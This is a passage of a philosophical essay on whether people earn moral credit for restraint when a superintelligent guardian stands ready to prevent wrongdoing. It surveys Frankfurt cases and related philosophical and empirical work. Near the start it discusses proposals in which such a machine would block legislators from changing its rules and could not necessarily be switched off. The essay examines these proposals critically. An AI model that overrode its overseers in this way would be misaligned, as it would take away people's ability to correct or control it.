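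The elected assembly in Persson and Savulescu's proposal would review the machine regularly and deal with borderline cases. For example, if people started frequently committing some wrong that the machine allowed, the case for preventing it would grow stronger. The machine would have a permanent black list of acts it must always prevent and a permanent white list of acts it must always allow. If assembly members were about to remove an act from either list, the machine would interfere with their decision. Persson and Savulescu accept that this limits democracy, but point out that democracy is fallible and cite Hitler's rise to power in 1933.

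The white list would protect people by forbidding the machine to steer them in matters that are their own business. But the machine enforces both lists, and does so inside the legislators' heads, so citizens would have to rely on it to keep within limits they could not enforce. The assembly could make small changes to what the machine does, but Persson and Savulescu do not say that the assembly could switch it off.

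The legal philosopher John Danaher argued in 2018 that interventions of this kind need not reduce political freedom. Pettit's definition allows for that conclusion, because power does not dominate people who effectively control it. Whether the conclusion extends to a guardian depends on whether people could control something much more intelligent than they are.

Luck (2024), in *Freedom, AI and God*, accepts that a friendly superintelligence would dominate people but denies that this must be a bad thing. He imagines a future in which humans, corrupted by luxury, decide to destroy every alien civilisation that might threaten them. A superintelligence that stopped them would be interfering against their wishes and beyond their control, but Luck thinks this would still be the better future. He concludes that people should want to be free, but not so free that nothing could dominate them "for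 the right reasons".

Luck discusses whether domination is worth having and makes no claim about credit, but two of his comparisons bear on credit. He notes that Sparrow's argument would apply to God, who could interfere with anyone at will. People who believe in such a God still praise one another for honesty. He also cites the philosopher Anca Gheaus, who argues that parents should have some dominating power over their children, because children could not get the care they need without it. Parents still praise a twelve-year-old who owns up to breaking a window, and they seem right to. Children bear less responsibility than adults, but the obvious explanation is that they understand less.

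### Interference by agents and by paint

According to *Moral Bio-enhancement, Freedom, Value and the Parity Principle*, Sparrow's objection belongs to a family of relational theories, on which people choose freely only if no third party controls how their desires form. One attraction of these theories is that they answer an argument by Savulescu and Persson, who say that women are by nature more altruistic than men but no less free, so making men more altruistic would not reduce men's freedom. A relational theory can treat the two cases differently because nobody imposed the women's altruism on them.

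Pugh thinks the same feature causes trouble. He tests these theories against Neil Levy's parity principle, which says that whether an intervention in someone's mind is permissible depends only on its costs and benefits, not on what kind of intervention it is. His example is a naval correctional unit that painted its holding cells a shade of pink after studies suggested the color calmed people down. Violent confrontations fell. The paint affected the prisoners' moods without offering them reasons. Critics of moral enhancement must therefore either explain why the paint is acceptable and a drug with the same effect is not, or condemn both.

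Pugh argues that this leads to a dilemma. If the freedom at stake is not very valuable, preventing serious harm will outweigh it. If it is so valuable that even preventing murder cannot outweigh it, then painting a cell pink is a grave wrong. He thinks Harris's objection, as usually read, fails in the first way and the relational objection fails in the second. Pugh allows that critics may still find a relevant difference between paint and drugs.

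The parity principle is about what it is permissible to do to people, but a similar problem arises for credit. Suppose that the freaky mechanism in Persson and Savulescu's example is a quirk of brain development that nobody designed. If only domination removes credit, the person with the quirk keeps the credit and Oskar loses it. This difference makes sense for freedom, because the quirk does not subject its owner to anyone else's will. It is much harder to see why the two should deserve different praise when they gave up the same plan for the same reason.

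### A guardian people choose

Sparrow objects less to people altering their own motives. At worst, he says, an earlier self tyrannises a later one, and within limits people have a right to do that. He mentions Ulysses, who had his crew tie him to the mast so that he could not steer towards the Sirens. A guardian that Oskar chose for himself might seem to be a similar restraint.

But a rope cannot decide to do anything else, whereas the guardian could go beyond what Oskar asked for when he signed up. Oskar chose to be in its power, but a man who sells himself into slavery has also made a choice. In a passage that Luck quotes, Pettit describes arbitrary interference as interference "without your permission or control". A republican should therefore ask for some control after signing as well as permission on the day.

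An arrangement with a notice period might provide it. Suppose Oskar can dismiss his guardian whenever he likes, but the dismissal takes effect only after thirty days. He cannot poison anyone tonight in a fit of rage, but he has the final say over whether the guardian stays. If the guardian is bound to honour the notice, it is hard to call the guardian his master.

Sparrow thinks a superintelligence that could break the agreement if it wanted to would dominate people, even if it never wants to. Avoiding domination would require making it impossible for the machine ever to want this. He doubts that anyone could build such limits into a superintelligence, and he is unsure whether a machine with them would count as an agent. If it did not, it would be more like a rope that restrains someone than a master with power over them.

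People might also choose a guardian by vote. Sparrow warns that even a democratically endorsed programme of moral enhancement would impose the majority's view on the minority. Those who voted against the guardian would have a stronger complaint about their freedom than those who voted for it. But if domination took away credit, they might also deserve less praise for the same restraint, because they had lost the vote.

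## Whether the guardian may be left out when judging the person

Frankfurt's defenders judge Oskar as if the guardian were not there, since it played no part in his decision. Neil Levy doubts they are entitled to. He thinks something that never acts can still change what a person is capable of, and people's responsibility depends partly on their capacities.

### A helper who never helps

Levy's *Frankfurt Enablers and Frankfurt Disablers* describes the opposite of Black. A Frankfurt enabler stands ready to help someone do something if a signal calls for it. Levy's best-known example comes from a 2008 paper. Jillian is walking along a beach when she sees a child drowning. She swims well but has a pathological fear of deep water. She knows about the phobia but wrongly thinks she could manage a rescue despite it. Without her knowledge, a kind neurosurgeon has put a chip in her brain. If she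 decided to save the child, he would dampen her fear and she would succeed. Jillian does not try, and the child drowns.

Levy holds Jillian responsible for failing to save the child, because she could have done it. Without the neurosurgeon, she would have panicked if she had tried, so she would still deserve blame for not trying but would not be responsible for the death. Yet the neurosurgeon did nothing. Just by being ready to intervene, he seems to have given Jillian an ability on which her responsibility depends.

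If an idle helper can give someone such a capacity, an idle obstructer may be able to take one away. Levy sees no principled reason to count the neurosurgeon but ignore Black. He suspects that people ignore Black because they assume, wrongly in his view, that a person's mind and its capacities are entirely inside their head. He argues only that Frankfurt's defenders cannot assume that Black leaves Jones's capacities intact, and does not claim to have proved that Black damages them. The same doubt applies to Oskar's guidance control, because the test for it is how his deliberation would respond to reasons without the guardian's involvement.

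### Two ways to use a Frankfurt case

The philosopher Florian Cova, in *Frankfurt-style cases User Manual* (2014), replies that there are two arguments against the principle of alternate possibilities, and that Levy's objection reaches only one of them. The indirect argument starts from an ordinary case:

1. Jones is responsible when Black is not there.
2. Black does nothing, so adding him to the story makes no difference to Jones's responsibility.
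3. So Jones is responsible when Black is there.
4. When Black is there, Jones could not have done otherwise.
5. So the principle is false.

Levy doubts the second step of the indirect argument, but the direct argument leaves out the first two steps. Anyone who reads the story of Jones and Black judges that Jones is responsible, without needing to compare it with another story. Cova thinks this leaves Levy in difficulty whether or not Black affects Jones's capacities. If Black makes no difference to them, the indirect argument succeeds. If Black does take a capacity away, the direct argument shows that Jones is responsible without it.

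Frankfurt argued indirectly, and so do Persson and Savulescu when they compare the owner of the freaky mechanism with someone who lacks it. The comparison between Oskar and Emil has the same form, so it is open to Levy's objection. To avoid the objection, we have to look at Oskar alone and ask whether he deserves credit.

Levy could say that people's judgements about such outlandish stories are unreliable. Cova answers that Levy would then lose his own evidence too, since Jillian's story is just as outlandish. In *Do intuitions about Frankfurt-style cases rest on an internalist prejudice?*, Cova and Naar summarise a more careful reply that Levy gave later. On this reply, even a reader who judges Jones without making a comparison may be assuming that Black cannot affect what goes on in Jones's head. If so, the direct argument relies on the second step without stating it.

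Cova also doubts that Jillian's case carries over to Jones's. Whether someone has *failed to save* a child depends on whether they could have saved it. The neurosurgeon's readiness therefore affects whether Jillian's inaction counts as failing to save the child, which explains why she is responsible for more. Voting for a party or stealing a car is different, because Black's readiness does not change the fact that Jones did it.

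This is a good answer for Jones, but a guardian mostly guarantees omissions. By Cova's reasoning, Oskar's not killing his rival belongs with Jillian's not saving the child, and an idle guardian could affect what Oskar is responsible for. Cova and Naar come close to saying so. They imagine a Jillian who has no phobia and chooses not to help, though someone would have stopped her from deciding to help, and they judge that she is not responsible for failing to save the child. Frankfurt reached the opposite verdict about John in "Sloth", a case with the same structure. But Oskar does give up the plan himself. He thinks about the rival's family and makes a decision, and we can describe that without mentioning the guardian. So if Levy is right about omissions, Oskar's credit for the rival's being alive is in more doubt than his credit for the change of heart.

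### A glass packed in foam

Cova and Naar then explain why some capacities can reasonably be treated as safe from an idle intervener, using the philosopher John Maier's distinction between specific and general abilities. A trained tennis player at the service line with a racquet and ball has the *specific* ability to serve. At home, miles from a court, she still has the *general* ability because she keeps her training. An intervener can easily remove a specific ability, which depends on what would happen in that particular situation, but a general ability depends on much more.

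The philosophy of dispositions offers a parallel. A fragile glass tends to break when struck. If it is packed in foam, it will survive the blow, but it is still fragile. The foam *masks* the fragility, meaning that it stops the glass from showing a property it still has. Similarly, a masked ability is one that a person still has, although something outside them would stop them from using it.

Cova and Naar also mention a less familiar case in which an object would *lose* its disposition as soon as the test began. For example, a sorcerer might be ready to turn the glass to steel the moment a hammer came near. Until then, the glass is as fragile as any other. Design C resembles the foam, because it would leave Oskar's decision intact and block the poison. Designs A and B are more like the sorcerer, because they would change Oskar himself.

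Cova and Naar think that responsibility always requires the capacity to respond to reasons, and that this capacity is a general one. Suppose that Jillian, without the neurosurgeon, leaves the child and then robs an old woman further along the beach. Nobody would accept her fear of water as an excuse for the robbery. So she has the capacity to respond to reasons even without the neurosurgeon, who gives her only a specific ability to save this child. Similarly, Black takes from Jones only the specific ability to do something else.

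Leaving the intervener out works for a neurosurgeon who is there for an afternoon, but a guardian stays for life. A reviewer raised this difficulty, and Cova and Naar concede a good deal to it. In their example, Mary cannot swim. If her fairy godmother gives her a potion that would let her swim for an hour, and she doesn't drink it, she has not become a swimmer. But if the godmother gives her a necklace that would make her swim like a champion whenever she entered the water, and Mary always wears it, people would probably say that she can swim, even if she hates water and never goes in. Unlike the potion, the necklace is part of her ordinary circumstances. So an intervener who accompanies someone all their life may change even their general abilities. Cova and Naar add that this does not affect ordinary Frankfurt cases, in which the intervener appears once.

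If the necklace gives Mary a general ability, a lifelong guardian presumably takes one away from Oskar. The foam comparison then no longer justifies leaving the guardian out when judging him, because the guardian is one of the facts about what he is able to do.

But Oskar loses only a narrow ability, since a guardian with good judgement, unlike Black, would still let him act on any good moral reason. Levy's objection may therefore succeed against Frankfurt's original story and still leave Oskar with everything he needs for moral credit. If a guardian with poor judgement would stop him even when killing was right, his deliberation could respond to fewer reasons, though perhaps no one would ever notice.

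Levy's reasoning also favours the guardian in one way. Suppose a man's rage would overwhelm him if he tried to hold back from killing. If an idle neurosurgeon makes Jillian able to save a child, an idle guardian makes this man able to refrain from murder. So the guardian would take away everyone's ability to do grave wrong, but it would also give some people an ability to do right.

### Whether Jones could have done otherwise after all

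Levy defends the principle of alternate possibilities by suggesting that Jones may not be responsible. Kadri Vihvelin also defends it in *Freedom, Foreknowledge, and the Principle of Alternate Possibilities*, but she accepts that Jones is responsible and argues that, as long as Black stays idle, Jones *could* have chosen otherwise.

She concedes that people can be responsible for acts they could not have avoided. If someone like Black had stood ready to make John Wilkes Booth shoot Lincoln, Booth would still be responsible for the killing, because it followed from a choice he could have made differently. To refute the principle, Frankfurt needs a Jones who could not even have begun to choose otherwise.

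Some interveners act only when the person begins to choose or do something against the plan. Vihvelin argues that such an intervener can never remove every alternative, because that first move is always up to the person. The argument applies to designs B and C, and also to design A if the guardian waits until Oskar has begun to decide.

Other interveners act on a prior sign, before the person has begun to choose. Almost everyone had assumed that these do leave Jones without alternatives, but Vihvelin disagrees. Suppose she bets heads on the toss of a fair coin and it comes up heads. Her friend Black can predict coin tosses, and each morning he works out how the evening's toss will go. If he predicts tails, he fixes the coin to land heads. If he predicts heads, he does nothing, as he did this morning. Vihvelin thinks she has won fairly, because the coin that evening had a one-in-two chance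 of landing tails and nobody had touched it.

The coin will never land tails while Black is at work. It can't land tails on the tosses he fixes, but it could have on the others. In the same way, Jones will never choose against Black's wishes, but he is able to whenever Black leaves him alone. Vihvelin thinks that anyone who infers "it must always happen" from "it will always happen" is reasoning like a fatalist.

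Vihvelin considers an objection like one Fischer made about Jones. If the coin were about to land tails, Black would have intervened, and if he had intervened, it would have landed heads. So if it were about to land tails, it would land heads. She answers that linking conditionals this way is invalid. For example, if she jumped off a bridge, she would have arranged to wear a parachute, and if she were wearing a parachute, she would survive. It does not follow that she would survive if she jumped off the bridge now.

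The bet is less convincing than the logic, because a gambler might well want his money back on the ground that Vihvelin never stood to lose hers. That complaint does not apply to Oskar, who did have something to lose. If he had been going to decide on murder, the guardian would have stepped in and he would have had no claim to credit.

Michael Fara's *Masked Abilities and Compatibilism* (2008) reaches a similar conclusion about Jones. Fara treats an ability to do something as a disposition to do it when one tries. Since something can mask a disposition without destroying it, Jones can keep his ability to do otherwise even while Black masks it. If that is right, even people who think credit requires an alternative can praise Oskar as much as they praise Emil.

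However, a masked ability may not be the kind that excuses depend on. A strong swimmer chained to a railing still has the ability to swim, as the glass in foam is still fragile, but nobody blames him for failing to reach the drowning child. If a masked ability were enough to satisfy the principle, he would lose his excuse. A defender of Fara's approach therefore has to explain why a masked ability is enough in Jones's case and not in the swimmer's. Vihvelin has an easier time because for her the choice is what matters. The swimmer could have decided to help, and people can blame him if he did not care about the child.

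"Could have done otherwise" may also mean different things in different contexts, so that Jones could have done otherwise in one sense but not in another. In *Alternative possibilities in context*, Kaiserman examines the proposal that the principle is true when read in the first sense. He grants that the proposal shows some initial promise but argues that it fails.

### What people judge when they read such cases

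Cova's direct argument works only if people who read a Frankfurt case judge Jones responsible. Psychologists and philosophers have asked non-philosophers about such cases.

Robert Woolfolk, John Doris and John Darley published an early set of experiments in 2006. In their main story, hijackers order a man to kill a friend who has been having an affair with his wife. In some versions the man wants to kill his friend, and in others he is appalled by the idea. Readers held him more responsible when he wanted to. Because the hijackers intervene, he is closer to Frankfurt's third Jones, who faces a threat and acts for his own reasons, than to the Jones whom Black only watches.

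Jason Miller and Adam Feltz (2011) gave participants a story in which Mr Green wants Mr Jones, a security guard, to steal Mrs Green's car at midnight. Scientists have hidden a device in Jones's brain that will send impulses at exactly midnight to make him decide to steal it. At that moment Jones decides on his own to steal the car, so the impulses have no effect. According to Cova, participants tended to hold Jones responsible whether or not they thought he could have done otherwise.

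Cova gave the same story to 200 people in the United States, recruited online. He first asked whether Jones could have avoided stealing the car and whether Jones could have done anything else at that moment, and analysed only the 179 who answered no to both. Of these, 163 (91%) said that Jones was morally responsible.

He also asked whether they had silently compared the story with one without Mr Green, since that would bring back the indirect argument. About 46% said they had. Of these, 94% held Jones responsible, against 89% of the rest, a difference that was not statistically significant. When he asked them to explain their answers, hardly anyone mentioned that Jones would have done the same without Mr Green. Most said that Jones had made a choice, or that he had acted on his own. But they had read three times in the story that Jones decides, or might not have decided, "on his own", so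 some may only have been repeating the phrase.

The largest of these studies, *For Whom Does Determinism Undermine Moral Responsibility?* (Hannikainen, Machery, Rose and colleagues, 2019), surveyed people in twenty countries and sixteen languages. In its story, set in 3072, scientists have secretly implanted a chip in Martin, who is deciding whether to kill his friend Adam for having an affair with Martin's wife. If Martin decides against it, they will make him change his mind. He decides to kill Adam and does so, and the scientists never interfere.

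Of the 2,887 people who read the story, the researchers excluded 362 who wrongly said that the scientists had to interfere. Among the other 2,525, 82% said that Martin acted freely. On scales from 1 to 7, the average ratings were 5.0 for his control, 5.9 for the blame he deserved and about 6 for punishment. Respondents in Asia gave lower ratings on all of these than people elsewhere. Their average blame rating was about a third of a point below Europe's and nine tenths of a point below that of the Americas. People who did better on a short test of reflective thinking blamed Martin slightly more, so the verdict does not look like a hasty reaction.

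Hannikainen and colleagues gave other participants a story about a murder in a universe where earlier events completely cause everything that happens. Only 47% of those who understood the story said that this murderer acted freely, and the average blame fell to 4.7. Frankfurt's view would roughly predict this, since people seem to care more about what caused an act than about what would have blocked the alternative. But the stories also differed in length and in the killers' motives, as the researchers point out, and people in several Asian countries judged the two men much alike.

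Neither Cova nor Hannikainen and colleagues included a version of their story with no intervener. The results therefore show that people blame Martin heavily, but not whether they blame him as much as they would without the chip. Martin also has an alternative. The scientists would let him decide to spare Adam and only then change his mind, which is design B in reverse. A defender of the flicker of freedom can agree with the 82% and say that Martin is responsible because he could have decided differently.

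All of these stories are about crimes, and the questions are about responsibility, freedom, blame and punishment. Nobody asked how much praise a person deserves for doing right while something stood ready to make them do it. If praise and blame work differently, as Wolf and Nelkin believe, we can learn little about Oskar from answers about Martin. The interveners are also people who want a crime to happen, even when they use a device, and they are present for only one decision. Readers might respond differently to a machine that prevents crimes, or to one that has watched a man since birth. Cova and Naar's necklace case suggests that the length of time could matter.

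Such judgements can still count against the frequent claim in this debate that requiring an alternative is simply common sense. Most people who read about Jones or Martin do not require one. The judgements can't show that most people are right, and if Levy is correct about the assumption behind them, a larger sample would only contain more people who make that assumption. Hannikainen and colleagues conclude from the variation they found that philosophers should not rest their case on whichever intuition predominates.

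A more useful experiment about the guardian would describe Emil to one group and Oskar to another, and ask each how much praise the man deserves for giving up the poison. A clear difference would be awkward for Persson and Savulescu, who think there should be none. If the two groups gave the same answer, Levy could still reply that the second group had left the guardian out without asking whether doing so was justified.

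## Whether the guardian could know in time

Every verdict on Oskar so far has assumed that a guardian could tell what he was about to decide in time to stop him. Frankfurt assumed the same about Black. From the 1980s onwards, Robert Kane, David Widerker and Carl Ginet argued that this assumption was unjustified, because whatever would let Black know in time also undermines the example. Philosophers call this objection the dilemma defence, since it defends the principle of alternate possibilities by leaving Frankfurt with two bad options. According to *The Kane-Widerker Objection to Frankfurt Examples* (Cain 2014), most philosophers regard it as the most pressing difficulty for Frankfurt cases that rely on a prior sign.

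### Too early or too late

In Kane's version, nothing determines Jones's choice until he makes it, as many libertarians require of a free choice. If Black waits to see what Jones chooses, it is too late to intervene, and Jones could have chosen differently. If Black acts beforehand to secure the choice he wants, then Black is responsible for it and Jones isn't.

Widerker focuses on the sign Black uses to predict Jones's decision. In his example, Jones blushes and a little later decides to kill Smith. Black would have stepped in if Jones had not blushed. Widerker asks whether the blush shows that conditions sufficient for the decision are already in place. If it does, earlier events determine the decision, and someone who thinks determinism rules out responsibility has no reason to agree that Jones is responsible. If it does not, Jones could have blushed, leading Black to stand down, and then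 decided to spare Smith.

A guardian that stops bad decisions before they form (design A) has the same problem. Suppose Oskar's evening goes like this:

- **Nine o'clock on Monday: the sign.** Oskar's pulse slows, as it usually does when he is about to drop a plan.
- **One minute past nine: the decision.** He gives up the poisoning.
- **Friday afternoon: the act.** He makes his rival a cup of tea and puts nothing in it.

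The guardian has to act before one minute past nine, so it must rely on Oskar's pulse. If a slow pulse guarantees that he will give up the plan, then his decision was already fixed by nine o'clock. An opponent who thinks determinism rules out credit will deny him any, and the story gives them no reason to reconsider. If a slow pulse is only a good indication, the guardian could have done nothing at nine and Oskar could still have decided on murder a minute later. If he gives up the plan in that case, he deserves credit, but he also had an alternative.

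A guardian that reverses bad decisions just after they form (design B) doesn't need an earlier sign, because it responds to the decision. But it avoids the dilemma only by letting the bad decision happen, and even a fleeting decision to kill is blameworthy. Oskar could have made such a decision and didn't, so he can deserve credit even if the principle of alternate possibilities is true.

The dilemma is an argument against Frankfurt, but it helps the case for giving Oskar credit. If the guardian can't be sure what he will decide, he keeps his alternative, and even people who think credit requires an alternative can praise him for his decision. If it can be sure because earlier events fix the decision, libertarians will deny credit to both Oskar and Emil, since the same events would fix Emil's decision with no guardian near him. The guardian doesn't take the credit away in either case. This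 does not answer Harris, who cares whether the rival's survival depended on Oskar, because a guardian that did not detect the decision in time could still block the tea. It also leaves a question for those who think that people in a deterministic world can do otherwise. For them, a sign can guarantee a decision without undermining responsibility, so design A works as described, but they still have to ask whether the guardian removes an ability that determinism leaves in place.

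### Responsibility for the sign

Ginet's version of the dilemma depends on how much control Jones had over the sign. Loutensock (2021), in *Ginet’s Argument Against Frankfurt Cases*, sets out its three conditions: Jones could have prevented the sign, he knew how to, and he knew that once it occurred he would be unable to avoid killing Smith. If all three hold, Jones is responsible for letting the sign occur, which he could have avoided, but not for the killing. If any fails, Ginet thinks Jones could not have avoided the killing even without Black, so calling him responsible assumes what Frankfurt set out to prove.

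The first possibility has a counterpart for praise. Suppose the sign is a phone call to Oskar's sister, and he knows that once he has told her about the plan he will never go through with it. On Ginet's reasoning, he earns his credit for making the call. That seems right, and much of the credit people deserve for resisting temptation may be for acts like this.

Loutensock thinks the third condition is too strict. A man with a drinking problem walks into a bar, not knowing that he won't be able to leave without drinking. He can still blame himself, because he could have stayed away. Loutensock also suggests extending Black's reach backwards, so that Black would also have forced the sign, whatever led to it, and so on back through Jones's life. A lifelong guardian already has that reach. But at each earlier step it would need to know what the person was about to do, which raises Widerker's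 question about the sign again.

### Replies that keep the sign

In one of his replies to the dilemma, *Libertarianism and Avoidability* (1995), Fischer argued that Widerker's criticism depends on rejecting a view held by the sixteenth-century Jesuit Luis de Molina. Molina thought there are truths about what a free person *would* do in a given situation, even though nothing determines them to do it. If Molina was right, anyone who knew these truths could step in only when needed, without ever making a mistake. Molina had God in mind, but a superintelligence would have to work from evidence, and it is hard to see what evidence could reveal a truth that nothing in the world has yet settled.

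Fischer later addressed the deterministic side of the dilemma. He supposes that a furrow of Jones's left eyebrow determines that he will vote for the Democrat, but makes no assumption about whether determinism removes alternatives. Black sees the furrow, so he knows how Jones will vote, and his device would act if the other eyebrow moved. Fischer thinks these facts together leave Jones unable to vote otherwise, and that Black's role is irrelevant to Jones's responsibility. If he is right, lacking alternatives is irrelevant too.

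*Fischer against the Dilemma Defense* (2012) raises an objection that looks decisive. If determinism does not by itself stop Jones from beginning to choose the Republican after his left eyebrow has moved, Black's knowledge that he won't cannot stop him either. It shows only that Jones will not begin to make that choice, not that he cannot. The same holds for a guardian that does nothing because it knows what Oskar will decide.

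Cain's reply to Kane is more promising. He imagines an atom that moves at random but never jumps. Someone wants it to be at a point *P* at time *t*, and can take control of it at any moment before then. When less than 1/*n* of a second remains, the atom must be less than 1/*n* of a metre from *P*, or the controller steps in. With under a tenth of a second to go, for example, it must be within ten centimetres. If the atom breaks this rule, there is always some time left in which to move it. If it never breaks the rule, it must be at *P* at time *t*, because its path is continuous and the distance allowed shrinks to zero. Yet nothing independent of the controller determined at any earlier moment that it would get there.

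"Undetermined until it happens" can mean that the event was still open at each earlier moment, or that even all the earlier moments taken together left it open. Kane's argument works only on the second, stronger meaning, and Cain thinks libertarians don't need to require it.

The construction suits a guardian better than it suits Black. Black needs Jones to make one particular decision, so his limits have to narrow to that decision, and a truly random process would almost never stay inside them without intervention. The guardian only has to keep Oskar away from one decision. Let *d* be the distance between Oskar's state of mind and a decision to kill, and suppose the guardian steps in if *d* ever shrinks to some small margin. If *d* never shrinks that far, then by continuity it is at least that margin at one minute past nine, and Oskar has not decided on murder. Most of his possible trains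 of thought would never reach the margin.

This depends on minds moving towards decisions without jumps, and a libertarian may well think that a free choice is exactly such a jump. A guardian with a safety margin would also steer some people who would have come very close to a terrible decision and then turned back on their own, so the people who would have earned the most credit would lose it.

### Two processes at once

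Alfred Mele and David Robb (1998) describe a case that doesn't rely on a prior sign of what the agent will decide. Bob is deliberating about whether to steal Ann's car. Black wants him to steal it and has started a second process in Bob's brain without his knowledge. At a set moment, that process will make Bob decide to steal the car unless his own deliberation produces the same decision at exactly that moment. His deliberation, which is undetermined, does produce it then. Ginet and Palmer (2010) summarise the idea in *On Mele and Robb's Indeterministic Frankfurt-Style Case*, writing that Bob decides by his own indeterministic process although circumstances ensure that he could not have done otherwise. Black doesn't have to predict anything, because he starts the second process whatever Bob is going to do.

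Widerker and Moya both ask what stops the second process from causing the decision as well. It must still be running at the set moment, or it could not guarantee the decision. But if a deterministic process is still running, it should have its effect, and then Bob's decision is determined. Mele and Robb answer that Bob's brain is built so that his own deliberation takes precedence when the two processes coincide. The critics doubt that the idea of such a brain makes sense.

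Someone could drop this claim and say that both processes cause the decision, as two gunmen who fire together may both kill their victim. That removes the mystery, and Bob may still be responsible, as each gunman is. But it is a bad model for an idle guardian, because Oskar's guardian would then have helped to cause his change of heart, and Frankfurt's argument for ignoring the guardian was that it had no part in causing it.

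Adapting the case to a guardian raises another problem, because the guardian has to prevent a decision. Black gets most of what he wants from a backup that produces the theft. A backup decision to spare the rival would not be enough for Oskar's guardian, since Oskar's own deliberation might produce a decision to kill the rival at the same moment. The guardian would have to block the processes in Oskar's brain that could lead to that decision. Mele and Robb describe something like this in an extension of their story, where the second process disables the neurons Bob would need for any other decision.

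### Blocked alternatives

In *Black the Libertarian*, David Hunt discusses blockage cases, in which blocked pathways in the brain are all that remove a person's alternatives. Jones's thoughts lead on their own to the decision to kill Smith, and by a freak coincidence every other pathway in his brain doesn't work. *Blockage Cases* points out that in ordinary Frankfurt cases the person can at least show or not show the sign the intervener watches for, an alternative Jones lacks.

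Pereboom offers the best reason for doubt. His example is an atom that can swerve at random as it falls. Inside a frictionless tube that fits it exactly, the atom falls just as it might have fallen outside, but it can no longer swerve, and it is unclear whether its fall still counts as undetermined. If the fall is determined, Jones's decision is too, and the case runs into the first half of the dilemma. Hunt admits he isn't sure whether blockage begs the question in this way.

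Moya raises a different worry, which matters more for a guardian. With the other pathways closed, Bob would have decided to steal the car even if he had learned that its alarm system kills thieves. So his deliberation no longer responds to reasons, as guidance control requires it to. A block that a guardian put in place years ago raises the same problem. If killing his rival were the only way to save the town's water supply, a guardian that was paying attention could let Oskar do it, but the block would stop him however clearly he saw the reason.

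### A step that has to come first

In Pereboom's own case, Joe is thinking of claiming an illegal tax deduction. He can refrain only for moral reasons, and only if he first gives those reasons a certain amount of attention. Giving them that attention is up to him, but it would not guarantee that he refrains. A neuroscientist has fitted him with a device that would make him cheat if it detected that much attention. Joe never gives the reasons that much attention, and he cheats without the device intervening.

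The sign is thus necessary for the better decision but not sufficient. The neuroscientist does not need to foresee what Joe would choose after showing the sign, because the device would act as soon as he showed it. Joe's decision to cheat also does not have to be determined by anything.

Hunt calls his examples of this kind buffer cases. In one, Smith humiliates Jones with a practical joke, and Jones's first thought is to kill him. Jones goes for a walk, nurses his grievance, gets a gun and shoots Smith. To decide against killing Smith, Jones would first have had to consider not killing him. He never did, but if he had, a device would have taken over.

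Joe could still have paid attention, and Jones could still have considered sparing Smith. Hunt replies that Jones's alternative is too slight to explain why he is to blame. People sometimes consider mercy and kill anyway, so considering it would not by itself have made Jones any less blameworthy.

*Blameworthiness and Buffered Alternatives* grants that the agents in such cases may be blameworthy, but argues that they had an alternative that helps explain why. The objection is most convincing in Joe's case. He could and should have thought harder about what he was doing. If he had, he would have done his part, and the device would have been to blame for the rest. Hunt replies that this makes a person responsible for failing to think, which is different from being responsible for the decision. Paskell (2025) raises a new dilemma specifically for these cases in *A Dilemma for Buffered Alternatives*.

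For a guardian, the necessary step has to lead towards the *worse* decision, and it is hard to find one that comes at the right time. If the step is merely considering murder, Oskar took it days ago. The guardian would have steered him long before he thought of his rival's family, and he would deserve no credit for what followed. The guardian could stay idle only for people who never consider murder, and they deserve little praise for not killing. Hunt worries that someone who never considered an alternative to anything would be too odd to count as a moral agent, but there is nothing odd about never having considered murder.

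The guardian might wait longer, until Oskar stops giving the rival's life any weight. Oskar came close to that point, drew back, and decided without the guardian's help. But if the guardian waits that long, Oskar has a substantial alternative. He could have let himself stop caring, which would have been a serious failing even if the guardian had then taken over. So the buffer either takes away his claim to credit or leaves him an alternative that a defender of the flicker of freedom could reasonably call robust.

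### What people can predict so far

No existing method comes close to giving the sign that design A needs. In the best-known brain study, Soon and colleagues (2008) asked volunteers in a scanner to press a left or right button whenever they felt like it. From activity in the frontal and parietal cortex, the researchers could predict which button it would be up to about ten seconds before the volunteers reported deciding, with about 60% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. Some of the same researchers later got similar accuracy, a few seconds ahead, when people chose between adding and subtracting.

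Fried, Mukamel and Kreiman (2011) recorded single neurons in epilepsy patients who already had electrodes implanted for medical reasons. This gave a better signal, but a much later one. They could detect with more than 80% accuracy that a patient was about to decide to move, 700 milliseconds before the patient reported the decision.

Other researchers predict choices from behaviour. Binz and colleagues (2025) trained a language model, Centaur, on more than ten million choices that some 60,000 people had made in 160 psychology experiments. When they tested it on people who were not in the training data, it typically gave a probability of about 64% to the choice a person actually made, which left about a one-in-three chance for choices the person didn't make. Psychologists' specialised models typically gave the actual choice about 57%, and Centaur nearly always beat them. Many of the tasks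 offered more than two options, so these figures are not comparable with those for the two buttons.

These were all trivial choices that people made repeatedly in a laboratory. Nobody has tested whether a sign exists for a one-time decision like Oskar's. Decisions to kill are so rare that even a sign that was wrong only one time in a hundred would mostly pick out people who were not going to kill anyone.

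Better machines and recordings will presumably make these predictions more accurate, but nobody knows how accurate they can get. If a decision is open until the person makes it, even a superintelligence couldn't predict it with certainty. The modest accuracy so far doesn't show that decisions are open, since a scanner misses most of what happens in a brain. High accuracy wouldn't show that they are determined either, because people can often predict what a friend will order for lunch without supposing that the friend had no choice.

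### A guardian that misses one in a hundred

An actual guardian would therefore make mistakes. Suppose it misses one bad decision in a hundred. Oskar still gives up the poisoning and the guardian still does nothing. But if he had decided on murder, the guardian might have missed the decision and failed to intervene. Anyone who holds the strict view that credit requires an alternative then has to say whether the guardian's fallibility gives Oskar one.

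Perhaps the misses have a fixed cause, such as the guardian being unable to read anyone who has a migraine. Two neighbours might be equally tempted one evening and turn back for the same reason, while only one has a migraine. On the strict view, only that neighbour deserves credit, though neither of them knows it. A defender can accept this, since what people are able to do often depends on facts they are unaware of.

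Pure chance is harder for the strict view to handle. If everyone has one chance in a hundred of slipping through, the view needs an account of how large a chance counts as an ability. If any chance is enough, people keep full credit under a guardian that fails once in a million years and lose it all under one that never fails, though nobody could tell which guardian they had. If credit grows with the chance, people deserve more praise under a less reliable guardian, which was already hard to accept when Harris's view implied it. And if the chance must reach some threshold, nothing about Oskar suggests where to set it.

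The best reply for a defender of the strict view is to deny that ability is a matter of odds. Someone with a lottery ticket has a chance of winning but is not *able* to win. Likewise, a murderer whom the guardian missed would be lucky, and nothing in his power would have made the guardian miss him. The error rate then no longer matters, but Oskar gets no more credit under a fallible guardian than under a perfect one.

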